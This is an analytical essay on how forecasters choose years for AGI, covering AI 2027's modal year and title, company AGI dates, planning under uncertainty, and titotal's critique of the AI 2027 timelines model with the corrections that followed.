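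Rewards are a poor substitute for these methods. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the wheel's effect, and scoring rules that reward honest probabilities did not eliminate the narrow ranges. A forecasting contest gives people a reason to correct for an anchor, but they may not know that one has influenced them.

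## Choosing one year for a scenario, a company goal or a plan

A forecaster who has guarded against anchors and round numbers still has to decide which year to publish. People choosing a year for a scenario, a goal or a plan often pick one that differs from their own median forecast, for reasons that may have little to do with when transformative AI will arrive.

### How AI 2027 got its year

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over coding at a leading American company early in 2027 and speed up the research that produces their successors. About a year later they reach superintelligence, meaning they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

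The year was originally Kokotajlo's median. According to AI Futures Project's record of its members' past forecasts, his median for AGI was already 2027 in December 2022, when he was working at OpenAI. It was still 2027 in January 2024, when the team started the first draft. Lifland, who did most of the work on that draft, had a median of 2038 at the time, eleven years later than the story's date for AGI.

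Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's date came from intuition. AI systems already seemed very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so companies mainly had to train them for those. This is a reason to expect AGI soon, but it doesn't show why the year should be 2027 rather than 2026 or 2029.

In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. He credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated when AI would master existing benchmark tests and then added time for the gap between those tests and real work. He also suspected that slower gains from pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, had already changed his intuitions. The team kept the story set in 2027. Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, wrote on launch day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027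 was still the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely and "would be annoying to change". Lifland has confirmed that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

The models published with the scenario did not determine the year either. Two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but the team built them late in the project. Lifland says they influenced the spacing of some milestones and otherwise served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. The year therefore rests only partly on evidence. When new evidence moved Kokotajlo's median by a year, the team did not change the scenario's year, and nobody knows how large a shift would have justified a rewrite.

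The other members of the team accepted 2027 because they considered it one of the most likely years, or close to it. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 by then. The project was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, and the team preferred to give one person the final say rather than write by committee. Lifland has since said that he could reasonably have pushed for a year between his view and Kokotajlo's.

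Someone whose median is 2031 can, without contradiction, think 2027 is the most likely year. Suppose that in April 2025 each man's belief followed a lognormal distribution that peaked in mid-2027 and had its median in the middle of the year he named. Those two dates determine σ, because the peak, or mode, of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by exp(−σ²).

| | Median | Sigma | Chance in 2027 | Chance in 2028 | Chance by the end of 2027 |
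|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | 0.61 | 23.8% | 20.2% | 39% |
| Lifland | Mid-2031 | 1.01 | 10.4% | 9.8% | 21% |

These curves are illustrations, not the two men's published forecasts. On these assumptions, Lifland would have thought AGI barely more likely to arrive in 2027 than in 2028, and would have put the probability of it arriving after 2027 at 79%. Alexander similarly suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means a 20% chance that events move at least that quickly.

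### The dispute over the modal year

After publication, one critic told Lifland that using the modal year felt disingenuous when the two men's medians were 2028 and 2031. The critic added that even 2030 would seem extremely soon to the public, and that if 2027 passed without AGI, many people would dismiss the writers and miss their point. Lifland replied that using the mode is acceptable as long as it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecaster's probability distribution and the writers are open about what the year represents.

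For a lognormal belief, the mode always lies at the percentile Φ(−σ). The belief used throughout this report has a σ of 0.9, which puts the mode at the 18th percentile and satisfies Lifland's rule. The mode falls below the 15th percentile once σ exceeds 1.04, so the mode of his own belief in the table only just passes. Under the belief with a median of January 2032, the rule allows any date from the end of 2028 to September 2039, so preventing misreading depends mostly on the label.

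Defenders of the modal year argue that a story without delays is easier to follow and criticise. One of them compared the choice to planning a project that would take four months if every step went as planned and six with an allowance for setbacks. A manager needs the six-month figure to schedule other work, but a colleague checking the reasoning may learn more from the four-month plan.

A scenario that leaves out individually unlikely delays can reach AGI before the most likely date. Suppose ten independent setbacks could each delay AGI by six months, and each has a 20% chance of happening. A writer who picks the likelier outcome at every step includes none of them. But the chance that none happens is only 11%, and the most likely number is two, so the scenario reaches AGI a year before the most likely date and would also fail Lifland's rule.

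Lifland also noticed that a writer who always chooses the likelier outcome for each month will leave out dramatic events. Such a writer would never include an event with a 3% chance of happening each month, even though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. He thinks the team probably included too few such events.

Another argument for an early year is that people need to hear about serious risks even when the chance is below 50%. Lifland gave this some weight, though he isn't sure it affected his decision, and he says he didn't explicitly consider how well the year would spread. A 21% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 would be worth a warning, but that is at least as good a reason to publish the 21% as to set a story in 2027. Someone who reads only the story can't tell whether the forecast probability was 21% or 60%.

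### The title

Most people who encounter the scenario see only its title, which has no room for a label. Kokotajlo had written a blog post in 2021 called "What 2026 Looks Like" and had promised to continue it. Before the team voted on a name for the new scenario, their discussions had persuaded him that the title should be short and contain "27". His first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which came with a proposed web address that included 2027.

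A critic whom the team had interviewed for advice early in the project later accused the team of sacrificing its credibility after 2027 to get attention before then. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have chosen another title if the critic had objected before the launch. He now thinks that only one of his three choices, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than *AI 2027*. He used it as an unofficial subtitle.

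Others doubt that the title will matter much. If AI is visibly no longer an ordinary technology by the end of 2027, few people will criticize the team for an early date, and if it still is, the title "AI 2029" would not have helped much. A supporter of the title believes that no alternative would have attracted as much attention. That may be true, and attention is a reason to print a year, but it isn't evidence that the year is right.

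Concrete dates let people grade a scenario before its main event is due, which a vaguer story would not. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%.

### How newspapers reported too large a delay

By April 2026, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) was calling 2027 "that prophesied AGI moment", although the same article reported that the scenario's writers had considered AGI by 2027 plausible. Other newspapers had made more consequential mistakes in their coverage of the group's new model a few months earlier. AI Futures Project identified three kinds:

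- The Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror implied that the group had been confident of a 2027 date.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with the date that the new model gives when every input has its median value. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- The same four newspapers treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's forecast, when the website used Lifland's inputs by default.

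Comparing the old mode with the new median exaggerated Kokotajlo's delay by about a year. Confusing his forecasts with Lifland's can produce a much larger error. In January 2026, Lifland's median for AGI was January 2035. A reporter who compared that with mid-2027 would report a delay of seven and a half years, although neither forecaster had moved his median by more than about three and a half years.

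The group accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new mode, so a reporter would have had trouble comparing median with median or mode with mode. It has since published both and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs. Sarma and colleagues still repeat the error, writing that Kokotajlo moved from about 2027 to about 2030, although the post they cite gives his median at publication as 2028.

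### Dates from companies and investors

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science and technology office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Anthropic cited, adds that these systems can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and that a company could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines the forecast.

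The event is therefore fairly well described, but little has been published to justify its date. Amodei writes that computing clusters should be large enough to run millions of copies by about 2027. That supports the number of copies, but not the claim that any of them will match a Nobel Prize winner. He also predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 and perhaps nearly all of it by about March 2026. Redwood Research knew of no other milestones that would have let outsiders check whether Anthropic's forecast was on track.

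Anthropic did not give a probability either. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but at other times the company and Amodei used words such as "could", which might mean 25%. Redwood Research assumed 50% for the sake of argument, but its own estimate was about 6%. It also wrote a test that readers can apply in mid-2027.

Anthropic worded the date as a prediction, and the quoted passage doesn't commit the company to delivering anything by then. But Anthropic was advising a government on AI policy, so it had an interest in the date being taken seriously, and it is also trying to build the system. Neither fact makes the date wrong, but because of them readers need the missing calculation more than they would if the forecaster were disinterested.

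In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sets March 2028 as its goal for an automated AI researcher. As support, the company reports that by its own measurements it had reached a smaller milestone, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. That progress makes the goal more credible, but it doesn't show how long the remaining steps will take.

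A company can set a goal earlier than its own median forecast, so the date alone doesn't show how confident OpenAI is. Under the forecast with a median of January 2032, the chance of success by the end of March 2028 would be only 6%.

Goals can also influence the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies adopted it as a shared timetable and invested to keep up, which helped make it come true. Similarly, if OpenAI hires staff and buys chips to meet its March 2028 deadline, it becomes more likely to succeed by then.

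Company leaders' short-term forecasts have been only fairly modestly overoptimistic. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that events they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for Anthropic's forecast, which looked about 22 months ahead, powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and September 2030. There is little reason to assume that the ratio holds over a longer period and for a much harder event.

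The investor Nathan Benaich's forecast for 2027 gives readers even less information. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine forecasts. Eight name an event that people can look for, such as a rule from Visa or Mastercard about who is liable when an AI agent makes a purchase. The ninth is just the words "AGI 2027", with no definition, probability or test. Its deadline is also unclear, because the report comes out every autumn and will include grades for its 2027 forecasts before the year is over.

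Lee also found only a short reason for choosing 2027, a remark that AI is progressing so fast that the report expects AGI that year. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes some of this progress, including Anthropic's figure that its model Claude led 26% of the company's measured research and development on AI models in August, up from under 1% in February. But Benaich notes that people set the tasks and supervised the work, and that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained improvement without them. The evidence supports fast progress, but not the further claim that AGI will arrive within about a year.

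Since 2018 the report has graded 69 of its forecasts and counted 33 as hits, or 48%. Those forecasts were mostly about investments, products, laws and research papers, so the hit rate is almost no evidence of how likely AGI is. The forecasts could be graded because many of them had clear conditions. For example, one of the latest misses was a forecast that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents.

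Lee offers two defences of the missing definition. The forecast may be a flourish for the report's tenth anniversary, and any definition would partly decide the answer in advance. The second point is a good reason to publish two definitions with a date for each. When a forecast has no definition, other people supply their own. The Hong Kong news site etnet, in *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」，《2026年人工智能現狀報告》揭示的地緣與商業震盪*, told readers that the report predicts, in a very certain tone, AI that surpasses the broad level of human intelligence. The original forecast gives only an abbreviation and a year, without that definition or that certainty.

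### Planning for a year such as 2030

Governments and companies preparing for transformative AI may pick a year such as 2030 and work back from it. Sarma and colleagues advise them to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not to optimise their plans around any date as a best estimate. They consider specific dates a much less robust signal than trends in computing power or investment, and recommend against committing firmly to any particular year.

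One problem with a fixed date is that the best time to be ready depends on costs as well as beliefs. Suppose an agency pays *E* for each year that it is ready before AI arrives, and loses *L* for each year that it is unprepared afterwards. Its expected cost is lowest if it is ready at the date *r* for which

chance of arrival by r = E / (E + L)

For the belief with a median of January 2032, this gives:

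| Cost of a year too late, compared with a year too early | Chance of arrival before the agency is ready | Best date to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times as high | 10% | July 2028 |
| Four times as high | 20% | May 2029 |
| The same | 50% | January 2032 |
| One third as high | 75% | March 2036 |

The planning dates differ by more than seven years, although every row uses the same belief about AI. An agency that plans for the median assumes, perhaps without noticing, that being a year early is as bad as being a year late.

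People disagree about whether preparing too early or too late does more harm. Supporters of early preparation argue that preparing late could leave dangerous systems without safeguards, whereas preparing early still leaves a country with technical staff and facilities for testing AI. Opponents reply that premature rules favour large companies, burden open-source developers and discourage research. Planners easily underestimate the harm to research because nobody can count the research that never took place. Sarma and colleagues present both arguments and recommend looking first for measures that are worth having whenever transformative AI arrives, such as expertise in evaluating AI systems.

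Other measures make sense only if transformative AI arrives early, such as strict near-term safety requirements, or only if it arrives late, such as a wait-and-see policy on jobs. For these measures, Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on observable triggers for reconsidering the plan. Their examples are AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research.

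A trigger helps only if it comes early enough. If "several weeks" means an 80% time horizon of two working weeks (80 hours), the horizon must double 4.6 times to reach one working year (2,000 hours). That takes about 19 months if it doubles every four months and 26 months if it doubles every five and a half. An agency that needs three years to prepare for AI with a one-year horizon would be too late in either case unless it completed at least the first 10 to 17 months of work before the trigger. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about retraining programmes and unemployment insurance, which can take years of legislative and administrative work to set up.

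For the same reason, their remark that the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 has "limited operational consequence" is doubtful. Three years may not matter to a government deciding whether to take AI seriously, but a programme that would be ready by 2030 may not be ready by 2027. An agency that needs dates for its budget can test its plan against several, such as the years by which a forecast puts the chance of AGI at 10%, 50% and 90%.

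The RAND review contains several factual errors, so its claims are worth checking against the original sources. Besides giving the wrong starting year for Kokotajlo, it states that full automation of labor requires economic deployment, although AI Impacts told its respondents to consider only feasibility. It also repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions, which rested on a misread spreadsheet column. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did the primary drafting, while people directed the work, checked the citations and revised the text. People make such mistakes too, so the language models may not be responsible. The planning advice depends little on these details, and readers can judge it by its reasoning.

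### What to publish beside the year

Whatever a year is for, its publisher can prevent most of these misreadings with five pieces of information. Someone who holds the example belief about an automated coder and sets a story in 2029 could print the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
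| Statistic | 2029 is the most likely single year, with a 13% chance; the median is January 2032 |
| Range | 10% chance by mid-2028, 90% chance by late 2042 |
| Conditions | No deliberate slowdown by companies or governments |
| Date of the estimate | 1 January 2027 |

A company with a goal would replace the statistic with the words "our target" and its estimated probability of meeting that target. A planner would add the costs that led to the chosen date. The date of the estimate is easy to forget. In *AI 2027*, readers would have learned from it that the year was the lead writer's median when drafting began but no longer his median at publication.

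## Testing whether the evidence produces the year

A forecast with a clear definition, a named statistic and an honest range may still give a year that the forecaster would have chosen regardless of the evidence. Readers can test for this as soon as the forecast is published. They can trace the year to its sources, change the measured inputs, vary the inputs that the forecaster had to judge, and ask why the event should come in that year rather than the year before or after.

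The timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 suits these checks because its developers released the code, critics examined it, and the developers replied in detail. The model forecasts when a *superhuman coder* will arrive. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as AI that would let a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent coding 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The simpler of the model's two versions extends the trend in METR's time horizon until it reaches the length such a coder would need.

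### Trace the year to its source

To trace a year, a reader lists every number in the calculation and asks where the forecaster got it. The answer should be a measurement, a judgement or another person's date. For the simpler version of the *AI 2027* model, the main inputs are:

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
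| Doubling time | 4.5 months | A judgement, after weighing measured trends of 2.5, 3.5 and 7 months |
| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (Lifland) or 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | A judgement |
| Chance that each doubling takes less time than the last | 45% (Lifland) or 40% (Jurkovic) | A judgement |
| Size of that reduction | 10% per doubling | A judgement, with no reason given |
| Extra time to make the coder fast and cheap enough | 4 months | A judgement, based on past price declines |

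A year passes this check if the reader can trace every number to a reason that could have turned out differently. Numbers based on judgement can pass, but the year fails if an important number has no reason behind it or ultimately rests on someone else's date. Most of the inputs in the table pass, but the 10% reduction does not, and it turned out to matter more than almost any other input.

The group also said 2027 was plausible because many researchers at AI companies thought so, a reason that came from outside its model. Their opinion may be informative, but a reader checking the evidence for 2027 then has to examine those researchers' reasons.

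A target year has to be traced back to the code, because a chart presented with a calculation may not be used in it. The second version of the model starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has compared AI systems with people. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best AI scores, and the curve reached the level of the best humans in 2026. But instead of that date, the simulation used ranges that the two forecasters had set by their own judgement, from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic and from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland.

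The S-shaped curve also rested on a judgement, because the forecasters assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0. The best AI score was about 0.6 and the target was 1.5. If they had assumed a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached the target. Their assumption was defensible, since METR's own estimates of the highest achievable scores averaged 1.67, but they could not have derived it from the data.

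### Change the measured inputs

The next check is to replace a measured number with a very different one and see how much the year changes. The forecast passes if the year changes substantially, or if the forecaster can explain why it shouldn't.

The shrinking doublings in the *AI 2027* model show what failure looks like. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes a fraction *s* less time than the one before, then *n* doublings take

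t = T × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) / s

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Ten doublings turn a horizon of 15 minutes into 256 hours, or about one and a half working months, which is what Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needs. Twenty doublings reach the same horizon from 0.9 seconds.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less |
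|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 45 months | 29.3 months |
| 0.9 seconds | 20 | 90 months | 39.5 months |
| Delay from the worse start | | 45 months | 10.2 months |

Assuming that AI starts out 1,000 times worse delays the superhuman coder by only ten months. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so no number of doublings can take longer than 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Any starting horizon and any finite target therefore give a date before the end of 2028 when the count starts in March 2025. The year depends more on the assumed curve than on the data about what AI could do.

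The recent doubling time, which is measured, still matters. If the first doubling takes nine months instead of 4.5, all the times in the last column double. A forecaster who uses this curve relies on that doubling time and on the guessed 10%, and hardly at all on the length of task that AI can complete today.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, pointed out this behaviour in a long critique of the model in June 2025. For each simulated future, the code picks input values at random from the forecasters' ranges. It also picks whether each doubling takes the same time as the last, 10% less, or 10% more. It then calculates how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to reach the superhuman coder, and shortens that time because AI systems speed up research along the way. The original code varied the doubling time and the required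 horizon between simulations, but kept the 15-minute starting horizon and the 10% change fixed.

One reader ran the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date stayed in mid-2026, while the median moved to 2035. The two results differ because some simulations keep the doubling time constant, while in others each doubling takes less time than the last. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 256 hours takes 46 doublings, which is 17 years at a constant 4.5 months each but still less than 45 months if the doubling times shrink. The data did affect the model's forecast, but only through the simulations with constant doubling times.

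titotal's other main findings concerned the speedup, the fit to past data, a chart and an argument about release dates.

The speedup is a multiplier, where 1 means that AI gives researchers no help and 2 means that progress is twice as fast. The forecasters set it at about 1.1 for early 2025, and Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 8.5. When titotal used the formula to calculate the multiplier for 2022, the result was about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. By Jurkovic's own estimate, AI tools made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

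To test the fit, titotal drew two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, through METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon before 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months in 2030. Because the data fit both curves, they cannot show that each doubling will take 10% less time than the last.

The team had widely circulated a chart showing the time horizon curving upwards to a superhuman coder in March 2027, but the model had not produced it. The chart's caption described doublings that were each 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. Kokotajlo and Alexander had both pointed to new METR results that seemed to agree with the curve.

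Finally, titotal showed that the shrinking delay between training and release counts against accelerating progress, though the forecasters had cited it as a reason to expect acceleration. If a company releases one system seven months after finishing it and the next after only one month, their release dates are six months closer together than their completion dates, so a trend plotted against release dates looks faster than the real one.

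### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo answered briefly in June 2025, and their group published a full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, that December. The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes.

The odd multiplier came from a programming error. Lifland had meant the *extra* speed to grow by a constant factor, from 0.1 to 7.5, and 1 to be added afterwards to get the multiplier. The code instead applied that growth to the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, this gives a multiplier of √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 instead of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. In the model, AI therefore sped up its own development far too early. Correcting this error alone made the median date nine months later.

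All the corrections together, including some from Johnson and a few from the group itself, had a larger effect. With Lifland's inputs, they moved the median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group considers 30% high enough to keep taking 2027 seriously. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to prepare, but such a large drop from correcting the code shows that 2027 was never as well supported as the original chart suggested.

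The group also withdrew the argument about release dates, agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose and apologised for the chart, where it had found another programming error. It added that the model's central path was lower during 2025 than the published curve, so METR's new results would have seemed to support the model even more strongly if the chart had shown the right curve. That may be true, but for months readers had compared new data with a curve that did not show the model's forecast.

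At the end of December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the model. In the new model, full automation of coding came about three to five years later than in the old one, largely because the new model assumed less help from AI before that point.

Lifland has said that the original model received perhaps 5% as much effort as the scenario, and that almost none of the scenario's many reviewers looked at the model before it was published.

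### What remains in dispute

The two sides moved further apart on the shape of the curve. The group now thinks it gave too little weight to shrinking doublings. Lifland told Filan that he had raised the probability he gave them from 45% to about 90%, but was very uncertain about how fast they shrink.

In response to the point about starting horizons, the December reply argues that the doubling time depends on the level of capability, not on the date. If AI had begun at 0.9 seconds, its doublings would have been slower at first and would have sped up to 4.5 months only when it reached 15 minutes. On this view, a critic who lowers the starting horizon should also move the whole curve to the right. Working backwards, each earlier doubling takes 1/0.9 times as long as the next, so the first would take 12.9 months and the ten extra doublings would delay the date by 84 months, or seven years. This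 is a longer delay than a lower start would cause with constant doubling times.

This is a fair answer to the nanosecond experiment. A reader changing the inputs should consider which of them would change together in the real world. But the defence relies on the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last, and how much less is still a guess.

The forecasters defend the shrinking mainly with Lifland's argument that the time horizon must eventually become infinite. titotal objects that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means completing tasks that would take a person forever. The forecasters reply that the horizon is defined relative to people, so the system only has to complete whatever people can complete, at a high enough success rate. Lifland imagines human coders sped up 100 times. If a coder has a 2% chance of solving a very long task in one attempt, the chance of solving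 it in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, which is above the 80% threshold. The example works only if the coder can tell which attempt succeeded, which is much of the difficulty in some long projects.

The argument does not determine the rate of shrinking, and Lifland told Filan that the difficulty of setting it is one of the method's two biggest limitations. He also said he hesitated to use past data to set the rate because his belief in the eventual shape is not very sensitive to those data. By the standard of these checks, that part of the forecast rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and he has been open about this.

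His way of choosing the rate had one safeguard. He estimated how hard various doublings are relative to one another before he knew what those estimates implied for the model, so he could not steer them towards a preferred year. The estimates suggested that the model's curve bends too early. From his own experience of coding projects, he expected doublings to get much easier only once horizons reach weeks or months. He found no better curve that was equally simple, so he kept this one but used a reduction of 8% instead of 10%.

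The choice affects the forecast date. If doublings take 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one working week (40 hours), and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, going from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten-year requirement takes 60 months instead of 37. That moves the date from April 2028 to the spring of 2030.

The two sides also disagree about *backcasting*, running a model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past. titotal treats a poor backcast as a serious failure. The group gives it less weight because METR's early data points are few, noisy and measured on different tasks. Once the programming error was fixed, the shrinking curve matched the past well, but the group admitted in its December reply that this was partly luck, since nobody had tested it before publication.

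### Is a guessed model better than none?

Beyond the technical objections, titotal thinks people should not base life decisions on a model that has neither a strong theoretical basis nor a tested fit to data, and advises them to make plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

The group answers that nobody can avoid relying on some forecast. Lifland's example is a student considering law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. The student is in effect assuming that AGI is far away if they dismiss it as speculation, or that it may be near if they avoid all costly commitments. Thinking "there is perhaps a 10% chance that it comes before I graduate" at least exposes the assumption to challenge. Strictly following the advice to prepare for extreme uncertainty doesn't help the student either, because it gives no way to tell which possibilities deserve attention.

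*The practical value of flawed models*, an essay on the dispute, praises titotal's technical work but finds the philosophical conclusions overconfident. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi treats the exchange as a success in which forecasters posted a wrong answer at length, received a careful critique and improved the model.

Critics who side with titotal also argue that if a forecaster starts with an intuition about the date, chooses a flexible function and adjusts its parameters until they feel right, the output only reproduces that intuition. Lifland said that he tried not to do this but probably did to some extent, and he agreed that the number of free parameters is a reason for distrust. These critics give more weight to a plain extension of METR's trend, because METR did not choose its data to suit anyone's date. Others reply that the plain extension also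 contains a hidden judgement, because somebody has to decide what horizon on METR's well-specified tasks amounts to automating research.

A formal model can also do harm by looking more reliable than it is. One participant recalled the economist Paul Samuelson, who for years projected in his textbook that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Readers might have been better off with no projection. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

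Some critics object to naming a single median. They would give only a range of medians, such as "between 2028 and 2045", because intuitions improve through feedback and nobody has received feedback on forecasts of superhuman AI. Other forecasters reply that choosing between two plans usually requires some idea of which outcome is likelier, and that a range this wide often gives none.

The case supports parts of both positions. Writing the model down led directly to a better forecast, because it let people find a nine-month error that they couldn't have found in an unexplained hunch. But the corrections only improved the arithmetic and added no evidence about how fast doubling times shrink. A model with guessed inputs is useful for finding out which guess matters most. The resulting year is only as good as that guess, so a reader needs to see how the year changes when other people make the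 guess.

### Vary the judged inputs

For this check, the reader replaces each judgement with values that other informed people hold and reports all the resulting dates. The forecast passes if its published range covers those dates, or if the forecaster gives good reasons for excluding any dates outside it. It fails if the forecaster publishes a single year when equally defensible inputs lead to a different decade.

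The table uses the two forecasters' requirements and the three shapes in their model. It starts from a 15-minute horizon in March 2025 with a first doubling of 4.5 months. It leaves out the speedup from AI and the extra time for speed and cost.

| Required 80% horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | August 2027 | December 2028 | February 2031 |
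| 10 working years (Lifland) | April 2028 | April 2031 | March 2039 |

The two men disagreed about the required horizon by a factor of 80. This disagreement moves the date by only eight months if each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last, by more than two years if the doubling time stays constant, and by eight years if it lengthens. Two forecasters who both assume shrinking doubling times can therefore appear to confirm each other's year while disagreeing profoundly about what a superhuman coder must be able to do.

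Changing one judgement at a time shows which matters most. With Lifland's requirement and a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the compromise value, the wait is 73 months. Using Jurkovic's requirement instead shortens it by 28 months. Using METR's two trends, with doubling times of 3.5 and 7 months, gives waits of 57 and 114 months, a spread of almost five years. If doubling times shorten or lengthen instead of staying constant, the wait is 37 or 168 months, a spread of almost 11 years. The shape of the curve therefore deserves the most scrutiny, although it had a single row in the original list of inputs.

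The range of opinion should come from more than one team. titotal sketched six curves, each with a story that would persuade somebody. In one, the fast trend since 2024 is the new normal. In another, the companies have used up the easy gains and the time horizon levels off at ten hours. The resulting dates for a superhuman coder ran from 2026 to never. titotal endorsed none of the curves, and a reader doesn't have to treat them as equally likely. The levelling-off at ten hours, for instance, has since failed, because METR measured a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Mythos Preview. (If titotal's ceiling refers to the 80% horizon, it still stands, at more than three times the latest measurement.)

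Lifland and Jurkovic did part of this check themselves. They asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch for their own inputs to the second version of the model, which adds up the time needed to close several gaps between benchmark tasks and real work. For the step from working with ready-made tests and clear instructions to working without them, Jurkovic's median was 3 months, Lifland's was 6 and FutureSearch's was 18. At the 2024 rate of progress, the medians for all the gaps add up to 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. The model's median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 with Jurkovic's inputs, 2028 with Lifland's and 2032 with FutureSearch's.

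The team did well to print all three results in the chart at the top of its forecast. The 80% ranges were also wide, with Lifland's running from 2025 to beyond 2050. However, the year in the scenario's title matched the earliest of the three medians.

A forecaster without code can do a smaller version of the check on paper. She writes down the two or three judgements she is least sure of, asks a few knowledgeable people who disagree with her for their estimates, and recalculates the median year with each person's numbers. If her median is 2030 and theirs are 2029, 2031 and 2044, she should report all four and explain why she prefers her own.

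### Ask about the neighbouring years

Some forecasts come with no model to rerun, only a few probabilities. A reader can still ask whether the chosen year differs from its neighbours for a reason. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2030 and 55% by the end of 2031. Nothing looks wrong until the reader converts the figures into hazard rates:

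hazard in 2030 = (50 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 29%

hazard in 2031 = (55 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 10%

A 30% chance of AGI over the first three years works out to about 11% a year, given that it hasn't already arrived. Her figures therefore imply that this annual chance nearly triples on 1 January 2030 and falls back 12 months later. She has to give a reason for the spike or remove it.

An acceptable reason has to apply to 2030 in particular. She might believe that a company will finish an unusually large computing cluster that year, and that the first system trained on it could be enough. If the ordinary hazard is 10%, the cluster would need to have about a 21% chance of producing AGI in 2030, since 1 − 0.9 × 0.79 ≈ 29%. Other people can then ask whether the cluster is on schedule, and why a system trained on it could not just as well arrive in 2031.

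The expected slowdown in chips, money and staff around 2030 can't explain a jump from 11% to 29% when the year begins. The fact that many experts mention 2030 wouldn't justify the jump either, because they may also be drawn to the round number.

If she has no reason for the spike, she can keep her figures for 2029 and 2031 and give 2030 and 2031 the same hazard, which is 1 − √(45 / 70), or 20%. The chance by the end of 2030 then falls from 50% to 44%. Her median moves only about six months, from the end of 2030 to July 2031, but her headline year changes. If she resists the correction although she can't defend the spike, she was probably attached to 2030 itself.

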